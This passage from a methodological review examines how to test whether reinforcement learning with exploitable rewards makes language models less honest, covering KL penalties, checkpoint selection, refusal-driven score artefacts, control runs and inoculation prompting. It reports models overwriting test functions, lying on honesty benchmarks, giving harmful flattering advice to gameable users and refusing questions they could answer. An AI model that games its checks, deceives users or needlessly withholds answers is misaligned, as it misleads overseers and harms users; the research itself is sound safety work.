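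GPT-OSS-120B showed the opposite pattern. In the prompted setting its misalignment hardly rose, and in the runs that combined prompts with documents it learned to hack while its overall misalignment score fell significantly. Training on the documents had raised this score before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning may have partly undone that change, which was recent and perhaps shallow. The effective-training explanation would predict this, since moving away from a starting model can erase bad behavior as well as good. Golechha and colleagues call the result surprising and do not offer this explanation. Whatever the cause, learning to hack did not reliably raise misalignment in their models.

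### One baseline penalty, several run penalties

In the prompted setting, Golechha and colleagues trained hackable runs with the penalty coefficient β at 0, 0.005 and 0.02, but trained the no-hack baseline only at 0.02. A hackable run at β = 0 therefore differs from the baseline both in having the loophole and in lacking the penalty that holds the model near its starting point.

Suppose training maximises average reward minus a penalty of β × KL(π‖π₀), with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. The best solution multiplies the odds of a passing answer by e^(1/β). At β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000, which would raise a pass rate of 1% to 99.6%. At β = 0.02, it is larger still. Penalties of this size may delay the discovery of an exploit, but they do little to stop a model from adopting it fully. They mainly suppress changes that earn no reward, which are the ones that could make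 the model less honest by accident. An unpenalised run is freer to accumulate these changes than the baseline is.

The observed effect of β varied. Olmo 7B scored 4.0% without the penalty and 4.3% with β at 0.02, so the mismatch probably matters little there. In a separate set of runs on Olmo 32B, one style of hint gave a score of 8.6% at β = 0 and 4.4% at β = 0.1. That difference is about as large as the full score of several runs in the table. It could reflect less drift or less hacking, or it could be chance, since each figure comes from one run.

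The penalty also changed how models reasoned. With β at 0.02, Olmo models more often wrote out a sincere attempt to solve the problem and then submitted an exploit. Golechha and colleagues suggest that this might explain the lower misalignment at higher penalties, but they tested it in only a few runs. Tuning β to equalise distance may therefore also change how honest the model's stated reasoning is.

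For the prompted setting, the cleanest comparison is between the baseline and the hackable runs at β = 0.02. Even those runs may have moved different distances from the starting model, because the baseline could learn little from the hard problems. The researchers logged KL distance during training, so they could also compare the runs at equal distance.

### Choosing a checkpoint after peak hacking

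A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. Golechha and colleagues tested every checkpoint from one run. For the other runs, they hand-picked a checkpoint from just after hacking peaked.

This choice is reasonable because by then the exploit has spread and the reward signal is about to fade, so each hackable model has been through roughly one transition from honest attempts to exploits. Stopping there also avoids the later collapses in some runs.

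But a no-hack baseline has no hacking peak, so the rule doesn't determine which of its checkpoints to use. Suppose ordinary training lowers honesty by one percentage point per 100 steps. If the hackable checkpoint comes from step 150 and the baseline's from step 400, the baseline has lost 2.5 points more through ordinary training, and the comparison understates the effect of hacking by that amount. If the baseline checkpoint comes from step 50, the comparison overstates the effect by one point.

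Misalignment may also still be rising at the hacking peak. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tested every saved checkpoint of its coding models on unrelated questions. An early-warning measure, computed from a fixed set of code-hacking prompts, began to rise about 40 steps before hacking did and about 45 steps before misalignment did. Misalignment therefore began to rise about five steps after hacking, and a checkpoint from before that rise would give a very different result from one after it.

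The early-warning measure explained 77% of the variation in misalignment between checkpoints. The paper cautions that both quantities rise during training, so a shared time trend could produce this fit. Similarly, KL distance and misalignment may both grow within a single run without one causing the other, and a plot of one against the other would still show a strong correlation.

In a better design, the experimenter tests both arms at the same series of steps and decides which checkpoint to compare before anyone sees the honesty scores. They can then plot honesty against steps and against KL distance from the starting model. If both arms fall on the same curve when plotted against distance, unequal movement could explain the honesty gap between them. That explanation is much weaker if the hackable arm is less honest at every shared distance.

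### Lying after ordinary coding practice

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) give the most direct evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can reduce honesty. They first trained copies of gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution, whose rules included being honest and never gaming an evaluation. One version of the constitution, "assigned rules", said the rules were binding because the constitution assigned them, while the other, "value-grounded", derived most of them from a broader value.

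The researchers then trained both models in hackable coding environments for 50 steps, with 40 tasks per step and eight attempts per task. As a control, they trained the same models for 50 steps on bug-fixing tasks from SWE-smith, which nobody had deliberately made hackable. In the control, a program restored the graded tests before grading, so the models couldn't pass by editing them.

The table gives the rate of lying on MASK's factual questions and the rate of hacking on Impossible-LiveCodeBench. The latter is a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass them only by using an exploit.

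| Measure | Assigned rules | Value-grounded |
|---|---|---|
| Lying before coding practice | 18.6% | 18.2% |
| Lying after ordinary bug-fixing | 25.2% | 22.7% |
| Lying after hackable coding | 29.4% | 20.0% |
| Hacking after ordinary bug-fixing | 0.5% | 6.4% |
| Hacking after hackable coding | 52% | 13% |

For the assigned-rules model, lying rose by 10.8 percentage points after hackable training and by 6.6 points after ordinary bug-fixing, the control. That leaves a difference of 4.2 points that value selection might explain. The value-grounded model lied 2.7 points more after ordinary bug-fixing than after hackable training. Averaged over the two models, hackable training increased lying by less than one point more than bug-fixing did.

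The model that learned to hack much more also showed the larger increase in lying relative to its control. Value selection would predict this, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

Khursheed and colleagues ran the control only once per model but the hackable training three times, then excluded one assigned-rules run because its reasoning was missing from most turns. They plot 95% intervals for single models without stating the values. If the test had 500 questions, sampling error alone would give a difference between two such rates a margin of about 5 points either way. The 6.6-point increase would exceed that margin, but the 4.5-point increase for the value-grounded model would not. Asking both models the same questions could narrow the margin. Neither calculation accounts for variation between training runs.

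An earlier stage of the same experiment gives similar evidence. Lying had fallen while the models learned the constitution from documents and worked examples, but it returned almost to its original rate after 60 steps of reinforcement learning, even though the grader gave no reward to answers it judged dishonest. Recently learned honesty may be easy to disturb, which would make models that have just been trained on a constitution especially sensitive to how far later training moves them.

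The control suggests that some loss of honesty can come from reinforcement learning itself. It doesn't show that distance from the starting model is the cause, because equal step counts don't measure how far each model moved. The control also isn't strictly an unhackable arm, because its tasks were all bug fixes, while the hackable training also included competition problems, synthetic exercises and rebuilding software libraries.

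### Exploits the control may have missed

The inference also depends on whether the control rewarded only honest work. Restoring the tests blocks one exploit, but a patch can still pass weak tests without fixing the bug. If the control rewarded such patches, value selection could have occurred there too. The rise in lying after bug-fixing would then not measure the effect of ordinary training alone, and subtracting it from the rise after hackable training would remove part of the effect the experiment is meant to detect.

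The hacking results are mixed on whether the control training taught exploits. After it, both models hacked less than before on Impossible-SWEbench, whose impossible bug-fixing tasks closely resemble the control's tasks. This suggests the control did not teach exploits for this kind of work. But the value-grounded model's hacking on Impossible-LiveCodeBench rose to 6.4%, and the assigned-rules model gamed the stated scoring rule in 30% of a set of mostly non-coding tasks, up from 23%. Those increases could come from undetected exploits in the control or from a general weakening of the effects of earlier training.

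An experimenter can check the control for exploits by regrading its rewarded patches with stricter hidden tests and reading a sample of those that fail. Even a low exploit rate can matter over a whole run. If the control used the same batch size as the hackable training, it produced 16,000 attempts. If 30% of them earned reward and 5% of those were exploits, training would have rewarded 240 exploits. It also matters whether the exploits clustered in time. A few scattered through the run might do little, but an exploit that became common on one type of task could cause a small version of the transition seen in the hackable arm.

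## Refusals and abstentions as a source of apparent dishonesty

If the hackable arm refuses, evades or says "I don't know" less often than the unhackable arm, it has more chances to lie. Its honesty score can then fall even if it is no more likely to lie when it does answer.

### Equal lying rates, unequal honesty scores

Suppose one model from each arm faces the same 100 questions under pressure to lie. The unhackable model declines 40 and lies on 24 of the 60 it answers. The hackable model declines 10 and lies on 36 of the 90 it answers.

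| | Unhackable model | Hackable model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions declined | 40 | 10 |
| Lies | 24 | 36 |
| Lies per question | 24% | 36% |
| Lies per answer | 40% | 40% |
| Possible lies per question if it had answered everything | 24–64% | 36–46% |

Under MASK's scoring, the models get 76% and 64%. Dividing by answers instead of questions removes the whole gap.

That division is fair only if the declined questions resemble the answered ones, and a model may decline exactly the questions on which it would be most likely to lie. Suppose the hackable model answered all 60 questions that the unhackable model answered, plus 30 that the unhackable model declined. Both models lied in 40% of their answers, so the hackable model lied 36 times. If it lied on all 30 extra questions, it lied on only 6 of the shared 60, or 10%. If it lied on none of the 30, it lied on 36 of the shared 60, or 60%. The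 hackable model could therefore be much more or much less honest than the unhackable model on the same questions.

The ranges in the last row of the table require no assumption about the declined questions. The lower bound is the lie rate if the model had told no lies on them, and the upper bound is the rate if it had lied on every one. The ranges overlap, and the hackable model's lie rate could be anywhere from 28 points lower to 22 points higher than the unhackable model's. Asking more questions would not narrow these ranges if the models kept declining at the same rates.

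Knowing why an answer is missing can narrow the bounds on a model's lying rate. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) develops this idea for a study of HIV in Malawi, where careless data collection had lost some test results at random. Suppose a server fault, unrelated to the questions, caused 20 of the unhackable model's 40 missing answers. The experimenter can discard those 20 questions, which leaves between 24 and 44 lies on 80 questions, or 30–55%. Refusals can't be discarded in this way, because the content of a question influences whether a model refuses it.

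### Which questions models decline

Models that learn to abstain are selective about which questions they decline. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice medical questions and varied the reward for "I don't know". At a reward of 0.3, the model declined 41.0% of the questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3% of all questions. Declining at random would have left at least 19% wrong, so the model probably declined mainly questions it would have got wrong.

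Abstention can also select only weakly for difficult questions. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested a version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fine-tuned to abstain more often. The fine-tuned model declined 395 questions that the supplied documents or general knowledge could answer. The original model got 43.2% of those right, compared with 49.1% of all answerable questions. The declined questions were only slightly harder than average, so the fine-tuned model gave up many correct answers. Both results concern selection by difficulty, and selection by temptation to lie could be quite different.

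An honesty test that drops refusals or counts them as honest hides differences in how often a model refuses. Research on social bias has found the same problem. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) compared responses to prompts about American and North Korean people with mental health conditions. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones, while two other models refused none. Many bias audits drop refusals before scoring, which hides this difference. Including the refusals didn't reveal it either, because most of the scoring tools that could tell responses apart scored refusals as unbiased. With refusals dropped, one language-model judge flagged responses about North Koreans 2.38 times as often as those about Americans, and with refusals included, the ratio fell to 2.03.

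### How ordinary rewards discourage "I don't know"

Most automatic graders give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess that is right 5% of the time earns 0.05 on average and an abstention earns 0. This is true whether or not the environment has a loophole, so the model in either arm can learn to stop abstaining.

The pressure against admitting failure can still differ between the arms. If one answer in a GRPO group of 16 is "I couldn't solve this" and each of the other 15 passes with probability 0.01, as in an unhackable run on hard problems, the expected advantage of the admission is about −0.009 (without division by the standard deviation). If each of the others passes with probability 0.5 because an exploit is spreading, it is about −0.47. Admissions of failure are therefore penalized much more strongly when an exploit succeeds. They are penalized just as strongly in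 an unhackable run on easier problems if it solves half its tasks.

This source of apparent dishonesty is hard to separate from value selection, because "I couldn't solve this" is also an honest statement. If exploits replace it, training has selected against one form of honesty. But correct solutions would replace it too, so its disappearance doesn't show that rewarding cheating was responsible.

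Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect in training that had no deliberate loophole. They trained four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, using PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. In every prompt, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but ordinary training rewarded only correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on unanswerable word problems from a test called UMWP fell from 30% to 8%. Refusals also fell for the other models and on two other sets of unanswerable questions, including SelfAware, which concerns general facts.

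In a second version, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for "I don't know" on those. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these problems, for example by deleting a necessary fact. In a manual check, about 87% of its changes were correct. The table gives refusal rates after each kind of training.

| Model | UMWP, ordinary | UMWP, with 10% unanswerable | SelfAware, ordinary | SelfAware, with 10% unanswerable |
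|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |

Changing a tenth of the training problems moved refusal rates by at least 69 points in three of the four models, and the effect spread from mathematics to factual questions. A difference that large between two arms could easily produce an honesty gap. Accuracy on ordinary mathematics mostly fell by five points or less, so these models had not simply stopped answering. The SelfAware score is harder to interpret because all the questions in this test were unanswerable, so a model that always said "I don't know" would score 100%.

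Training for long reasoning seems to have a similar effect. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that it improved accuracy but made models worse at abstaining. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models from six families with versions trained only to follow instructions. The reasoning models were better at answering than at abstaining, while the instruction-only versions were better at abstaining. The paper attributes this to the reasoning training, although finished models can also differ in other parts of their training.

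The closest evidence on lying comes from a second experiment by Khursheed and colleagues. They rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems and penalised it for answering the same requests in plain form. After 60 steps, the model gave seriously harmful answers to 82% of the rewritten requests, up from 8%. Its lying on MASK also rose. Models that had first learned a written constitution eventually gave harmful answers about as often, but their lying barely rose. Losing refusals on one kind of request therefore doesn't always produce more lies elsewhere. To tell whether it did in gpt-oss-20b, we would need to compare the model's evasions on MASK, and its lies per committed answer, before and after training.

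### Rewards that pay for abstaining

An experimenter might try to protect abstention by giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) note in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that a growing number of researchers train models with this scheme. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for λ = 1 and about 82% for λ = 4.5.

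Training doesn't always reach that threshold. *KARL* (2026) reports that fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 led to excessive abstention early in training, followed by collapse. On hard questions, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. If a group has 15 wrong answers and one "I don't know", the abstention's advantage is 3.87 after division by the standard deviation. Once the model always abstains, its groups are saturated.

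Che and colleagues show that training can make a model refuse questions it knows the answers to. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of trivia questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong. The model had to begin each response with a token that marked it as an answer or a refusal. On 500 new questions of the kind it usually got right, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time.

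Repeating the training without the reward signal from the harder questions kept the median probability of answering the easy ones at 1.000 in all three paired runs, so the penalties on hard questions had made the original model stop answering easy ones. A test that counts lies per question would have scored that model as extremely honest. In a single run, a 7B model stopped answering for about 6,000 steps and then resumed, so the choice of checkpoint could reverse the result of a comparison.

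GRPO can change the threshold as well. Che and colleagues prove that when answers become rare, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the effect of the penalty's size. If one response in a group of 16 answers and the other 15 abstain, that answer has an advantage of 3.87 if right and −3.87 if wrong, whatever the value of λ, so the effective threshold becomes 50%. At λ = 4.5, a model that is right 60% of the time loses 1.2 points per answer on average, yet training pushes it to answer.

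Newer designs try to avoid these failures. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) makes the reward for refusing depend on an estimate of the model's chance of success. If the scaled estimate is 0.7, refusing earns 0.3, apart from an adjustment that discourages collapse. Tsvilodub and colleagues discourage a model from reasoning further once it has worked out whether information is missing. Their reward improved abstention by 14.7% on average across four models. Che and colleagues require an answer every time and train the model to report its confidence, then apply a confidence threshold after training.

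The same reward can also affect two models very differently. At a reward of 0.3 for "I don't know", Granite-3.3-2B declined every medical question, while Qwen3-4B declined 41.0%. Adding such a reward to both arms therefore doesn't guarantee that they will abstain equally often.

### When a judge reads deflection as misalignment

A judge can also count a non-answer directly as evidence of bad character. Golechha and colleagues found that the judges in the tests they replicated sometimes scored deflection, gibberish, confusion and academic discussion as misaligned. These judges had worked well for Anthropic's Claude but not for smaller open models.

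When asked about their goals, many open models replied that they had none, and the judge counted this deflection as misalignment. In the test where a model can sabotage a monitoring system, the judge labeled garbled notes "strategic reasoning". Another judge flagged discussions of self-preservation even when the model explicitly rejected the idea. A fourth scored helpful safety advice 17 out of 100 because it mentioned firearms, and any score below 20 counted as misaligned.

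Golechha and colleagues replaced all the judges with one strict scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, which flags a response only for clear signs such as evil intent, power-seeking or deliberate harm. They also dropped the test about goals and one that offered the model a chance to copy itself elsewhere. The offer was written in a simple cipher that most of the models couldn't read, so those models scored 0% whatever their inclinations.

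The new rubric removes false alarms, but it labels gibberish and deflection "aligned", which can bias the comparison the other way. Suppose 20 of a model's 100 responses are gibberish and 8 of the readable 80 are misaligned. The misalignment rate is 28% if gibberish counts as misaligned, 8% under the new rubric, and 10% among readable responses alone. If reinforcement learning garbles one arm's text more than the other's, counting gibberish as misaligned makes that arm look worse, while the new rubric makes it look better.

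MASK's more mechanical procedure has a related weakness. It checks whether a response contradicts one chosen statement, so it doesn't count a misleading response as a lie if the response avoids that statement. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) found low agreement between MASK's labels and those of a judge that read the full transcript. The judge often found lies in responses MASK had labelled honest. The paper describes this problem as less serious when researchers use MASK to compare models. That is reasonable if the models evade in similar ways, but the two training arms may evade differently.

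### What to report

Each response should fall into one category, and the report should give every category as a share of all questions.

| Category | Rule |
|---|---|
| Truth | The claim matches the model's neutral answer, and that answer is correct |
| Error | The claim matches the neutral answer, but that answer is wrong |
| Lie | The claim contradicts the neutral answer |
| Refusal | The response is readable but makes no claim, as in an evasion or "I don't know" |
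| Incoherent text | The response contains no readable claim because it is garbled, empty or cut off |

If the neutral answers conflict, the claim belongs in a separate category for questions without a stable belief. Some responses contain a disclaimer followed by an answer. Kashif and colleagues recommend recording these separately instead of counting them as refusals or answers. For an honesty test, the experimenter can classify the claim as usual and record the disclaimer separately.

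Small details of how responses are counted can change the results. Kashif and colleagues identified refusals partly by searching for phrases such as "I can't". In one dataset, the original search missed 20 refusals because they contained a curly apostrophe. This error made Llama seem to refuse North Korean prompts 1.15 times as often as American ones, when the true ratio was 1.76. Discarding unreadable responses can also change the sample. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) excluded responses in the wrong format from one deception test, and one of its models had difficulty producing the right format after fine-tuning.

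A comparison should report the starting model's rates alongside those of both runs. If the starting model declined 40 of the 100 questions in the opening example, then training in the hackable run made it decline less often. If it declined 10, training in the unhackable run made it decline more often, and it would be wrong to conclude that cheating made the model less cautious.

*SAVeR²* (2026) notes that safety training can make models refuse benign prompts that look harmful. To help explain a model's refusals, an experimenter can ask it harmless questions about the same subjects without pressure to lie. If the unhackable model declines 35% of these questions and 40% under pressure, most of its refusals probably reflect general caution. If it declines only 2% without pressure but 40% with it, it is probably refusing because of the pressure, perhaps as an alternative to lying.

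Both models should also take a forced-choice version of the test, in which they must pick one of two claims. Suppose the unhackable model lies on 16 of the 40 questions it had declined, and the hackable model lies on 4 of its 10. If their other answers stay the same, both lie on 40% of all questions, and different refusal rates explain the original gap. If the unhackable model instead lies on none of its 40 and the hackable model still lies on 4 of its 10, the unhackable model lies on 24% of all questions and the hackable model on 40%, which is a wider gap than before.

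Forced choice doesn't eliminate refusals. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, asks for A or B but still counts the responses that are neither, separately for each model and condition. It then repeats the analysis with each missing response replaced by the most common answer to that item. Forcing a choice may also change what a model will output, since choosing between two sentences is a different task from drafting a press release. Experimenters should therefore report the forced-choice rates alongside the ordinary ones, and use the same two options in the neutral questions so they can still tell a lie from an error.

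## Control runs that change one thing at a time

Logs and honesty tests can show that two arms differ in skill, reward variance, distance from the starting model or refusals, but not which difference lowered the honesty score. To find out, an experimenter needs control runs that each change one link between the loophole and the score while holding as many others as possible fixed.

### Checking that the patch works

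The unhackable arm is a good control only if its patch removes the exploit and changes little else. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* introduces 8,993 written scenarios in which a model chooses commands for an automated job and is told in the prompt how a program will calculate its reward. In one, a drone surveys a warehouse after a fire and earns a point for each hot spot in its images. The model can raise the score by starting new fires with a welding torch and deleting the torch from the flight log. OpenAI's o3 wrote hackable scenarios like this one, and a language model then made minimal edits to produce a version of each without the exploit.

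*Appendices supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking* reports that human reviewers checked 25 scenarios of each kind and found that 22 of the hackable ones (88%) and 16 of the unhackable ones (64%) worked as intended. All 25 hackable scenarios contained an exploit, but three were rejected for serious errors in the code that classifies responses. Of the 25 meant to be unhackable, 17 had no exploit, five were ambiguous and three were hackable. With so few scenarios, the true figure behind the 64% could plausibly lie anywhere between about 45% and 80%. Still, it makes sense that patching is harder, since it must block every exploit, while a hackable scenario needs only one that works.

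If a patch fails on even a quarter of the tasks, the model in the supposedly unhackable arm could still learn to cheat almost whenever it can. In one experiment in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO on a mixture in which a quarter of the tasks rewarded breaking a stated rule more than any permitted strategy. After 128 updates, the model broke the rule profitably in 97.9% of its attempts at a task of this kind.

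An audit before training gives only a lower bound on the number of loopholes. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, the original attacker found exploits in 11 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. With the same prompt, the stronger model Sonnet 5.5 found exploits in 28, 29 and 28 tasks over three runs, or 35 different tasks in total. Reinforcement learning searches much longer, since it samples many answers to each problem and reinforces whatever earns reward.

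An experimenter should have the strongest available model try to exploit the patched environment before training, and should regrade a sample of the rewarded answers afterwards. The final model from the hackable run has already learned to exploit the original environment, so the experimenter can also run it in the patched one and check that its exploits get no reward.

Even a working patch doesn't make the unhackable arm a neutral baseline. In tests reported with the scenario dataset, GPT-4.1-mini hacked less after it was trained to imitate sample answers to non-hackable scenarios only, without reinforcement learning. If honest practice also makes a model more honest elsewhere, part of the gap between the arms comes from improvement in the unhackable one. For example, if lying starts at 30% and ends at 40% in the hackable arm and 20% in the unhackable arm, only half of the 20-point gap is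 a loss of honesty. The experimenter needs the starting model's score to separate that loss from the unhackable arm's improvement.

### Leaving the loophole open without paying for it

A more specific control keeps the exploit available but removes its reward. *Steering RL Training* compares several ways of doing this with Qwen3-4B, trained on LeetCode programming problems. A function named in the prompt, run_tests(), decides whether each program passes. When the loophole is open, a program can replace the real tests by defining its own run_tests(), perhaps one that does nothing.

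Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of its answers. When trained with the loophole open, it found the exploit after about 80–100 of the 200 steps. Averaged over three seeds, the trained models hacked in about 79% of test answers. In another 14%, they solved the problem correctly but also tried to replace the tests. Models trained without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time, even though the loophole was open during testing.

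The researchers then trained models with the loophole open and two interventions. A penalty subtracts the reward for a correct solution from every answer that a monitor flags as an exploit. Screening removes flagged answers from the group before the algorithm calculates advantages. In the cleanest version, the monitor uses the full set of real tests and makes no mistakes.

The two interventions give GRPO different signals. For example, a group of 16 answers might contain one correct solution, three failures and 12 exploits, with a reward of 1 for passing.

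| Treatment of exploits | Advantage of the correct solution | Advantage of a failure | Advantage of an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 0.19 | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| Penalty | 0.94 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Screening | 0.75 | −0.25 | none |

The penalty makes exploits less likely, while screening only stops reinforcing them. With a perfect monitor, hacking stayed at about 0% under the penalty and rose to 0.9% under screening. In the screened runs, the model increasingly tried to replace the tests even when its solution was correct. Those answers still earned reward, which may have helped the exploit persist.

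Models trained with either intervention also solved more problems than the models trained without a loophole (p < 0.01). The researchers had not expected this, and suggest that models may attempt something like hacking even without a loophole, or that hacking goes along with poor reasoning.

The reward rule probably doesn't explain the difference in skill, at least for the penalty. An exploit that gains 1 and loses 1 ends up with the same reward as an honest failure, which is also what it would get without the loophole. The difference could come from the prompts, which did not mention the evaluation function in the runs without a loophole. It could also be chance, because the significance test compares problems after averaging over the three runs and so doesn't allow for variation between runs. Whatever the cause, removing the exploit's reward did not reproduce the patched arm's skill, so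 an honesty difference between a penalised arm and a patched one could come from skill.

With an imperfect monitor, this control can still reward cheating on hard problems. Suppose the monitor mislabels 10% of answers of each kind. An exploit then earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 on average. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability p earns p − 0.1, because the monitor wrongly penalises a tenth of such attempts. The exploit therefore earns a higher average reward whenever p is below 20%.

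The benchmark included a penalty with a monitor of this accuracy. One of the three runs with this penalty learned to hack, and the average hacking rate was 15%. Less accurate monitors also went with weaker coding performance, with a correlation between accuracy and performance of 0.75 for penalties and 0.83 for screening. Using an inaccurate monitor therefore changes how much the model learns as well as whether hacking is rewarded.

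Shen derives how large a penalty has to be when rule-breaking does not earn exactly the same as honest success. If V_c is the highest reward available within the rules and V_s the highest available by breaking them, the best permitted strategy wins only if the penalty exceeds

V_s − V_c.

With V_c = 0.6 and V_s = 0.9, a penalty of 0.2 would leave rule-breaking ahead by 0.1, while a penalty of 0.4 would put the permitted strategy ahead by 0.1. This comparison covers only the best strategy of each kind. A model that rarely finds the best permitted strategy may need a larger penalty before following the rules earns more reward on average.

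In one of Shen's tests, removing the incentive left skill unchanged. On 32 new tasks whose requirements for evidence changed during the work, a model trained only for task reward finished without breaking a rule in 53.1% of attempts, compared with 89.1% for a model trained with the penalty. Both completed all of the real work, so a difference in finished work can't explain the gap. But because both reached the maximum score, the test can't show whether one would do better on harder tasks.

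### Two kinds of user in one run

An experimenter can put hackable and unhackable situations in the same run instead of training separate models. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) did this with simulated users in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. Half the users were gameable, meaning they rewarded advice that pleased them at the time but harmed them later. The others gave feedback that roughly matched their real interests.

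In one environment, a 23-year-old aspiring fashion model asks whether to start smoking to stay thin and wants encouragement, while a 31-year-old parent mentions smoking as a way to cope with stress but asks for healthy alternatives. After training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct told the first user "Go for it!" and suggested relaxation exercises to the second.

Eshuijs and colleagues trained 11 models, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, in three environments and with three seeds each. A second language model rated how harmfully each answer exploited the user, on a scale from 1 to 10. The main measure is

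exploitation gap = average rating with gameable users − average rating with non-gameable users.

Both averages come from the same model after the same updates. A general loss of skill or drift from the starting model would probably affect advice to both kinds of user, so it could not easily produce a large gap between the averages. This mostly rules out several explanations that complicate a two-arm comparison.

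Comparing gameable users with others in the same run also cancels out a general loss of honesty. Suppose exploitation rises from 2 to 6 with gameable users and from 2 to 5 with the others. The gap is only 1, although the model now treats the second group much worse, and their feedback never rewarded manipulation. The value-selection hypothesis is about this kind of spread, so a mixed run can hide the effect that the hypothesis is meant to explain. A separate run with only non-gameable users would reveal it.

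The mixed design also leaves some differences between the two kinds of user. They write different messages, so the model might treat them differently before any training, and the experimenter should subtract that initial gap. Rewards may also vary more within groups for one kind of user than for the other. Eshuijs and colleagues summarise each run by its largest gap during training, after smoothing. This tends to give noisy runs larger values, because the maximum of a fluctuating series is higher than its average even when nothing has changed.

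Their results still show that reward alone does not determine how a model behaves. In an environment where the model acts as a life coach, the three largest Qwen1.5 models, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, reached similar rewards by the end. But the 4B model's exploitation gap rose above those of the two smallest models, while the 7B and 14B models exploited gameable users much less. Some of the highest-rewarded answers encouraged harmful behaviour, while others received similar rewards for safer advice, which helps to explain the difference.

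Across all 11 models, larger ones exploited users less in the life-coach environment (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and gap) but more when giving general advice (0.81) or discussing politics (0.72). A control that works for one environment or model size may therefore not work for another.

### Changing what the act means

Penalties change the reward for an exploit. The opposite approach keeps the exploit and its reward but changes whether using it counts as cheating. If honesty still falls, the rewards or the amount of training may be responsible. If it no longer falls, whether the rewarded act counts as cheating probably matters.

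Shen builds pairs of tasks that come close to this ideal. The model has to complete a set of jobs and can send some of them to an outside service. One version of the instructions permits enough requests for the most productive plan, while the other caps requests below that number, though the software does not enforce the cap. The versions differ only in how many requests they permit, with the same tools, jobs and reward for every sequence of actions. The same request can therefore be legitimate in one version and a violation in the other.

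Training for task reward made the model more productive in both versions and made violations much more common where the limit was low. The violating model did more real work, so its rule-breaking did not come with a loss of skill. In a second workflow, the reward depended on validation reports instead of actual repairs, and the reported score rose almost to its maximum while the real repair work declined.

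These two workflows could help separate skill from value selection. An experimenter could train one arm on tasks with permission and another on the same tasks without it, then give both an unrelated honesty test. If honesty fell only in the arm without permission in both workflows, a loss of skill would be a poor explanation. This is because violations accompany more real work in one workflow and less in the other. The experimenter would also need to log rewards during training, since they might still diverge between the arms if a model that obeys the lower limit earns less.

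Inoculation prompting applies the same idea to cheating on tests. During training, a prompt tells the model that the exploit is acceptable. The exploit still earns full reward, but it no longer goes against the instructions. The experimenter removes the prompt before evaluating the model.

### Hackers with and without permission

Jose and Stastny compare three training arms for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with five runs in each. The first trains in the hackable environment with a prompt that lists possible hacks, and the second trains in the patched version. The third, the inoculated arm, uses the hackable environment and the same list, followed by a sentence or two giving permission to hack. One version of this permission says the only goal is to pass the grading script. The other says hacking will help the developers test their environments and describes it as "helpful, aligned behavior".

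Their misalignment score averages ten measures. Eight are ratings of conversations in which another model, the auditor, tries to provoke bad behaviour, including deceiving a user without being asked to. The other two come from the blackmail and framing scenarios in Golechha and colleagues' replication. The average therefore measures general misconduct, not just dishonesty.

The five runs of uninoculated hackers scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Inoculated models also learned to hack, but they scored very similarly to models that never did.

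The inoculated arm is the most informative about reward curves. Inoculated and uninoculated hackers practise on the same problems, earn the same reward for the same tricks and end up with groups in which nearly every answer passes. Neither gets much practice at solving the problems properly. If poor skill or a burst of reward variance were enough to cause misalignment, the inoculated hackers should have become misaligned too. They did not, which suggests that the effect depends on how the model interprets the rewarded behaviour in context.

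This comparison also avoids a problem with the patched arm. The tests in the hackable environment are deliberately wrong, and Jose and Stastny do not say whether the patched version corrects them. If the tests are still wrong, the patched models may have stayed well behaved only because they earned almost no reward and training barely changed them.

Training in the patched environment may have had some effect on the models first trained on synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. Excluding the blackmail scenario, on which these models already scored very high, their average score was 0.298 before reinforcement learning, 0.334 after training in the patched environment and 0.432 after training in the hackable one. The rise of 0.036 in the patched environment may be noise, but if it is real, those runs must have received some learning signal.

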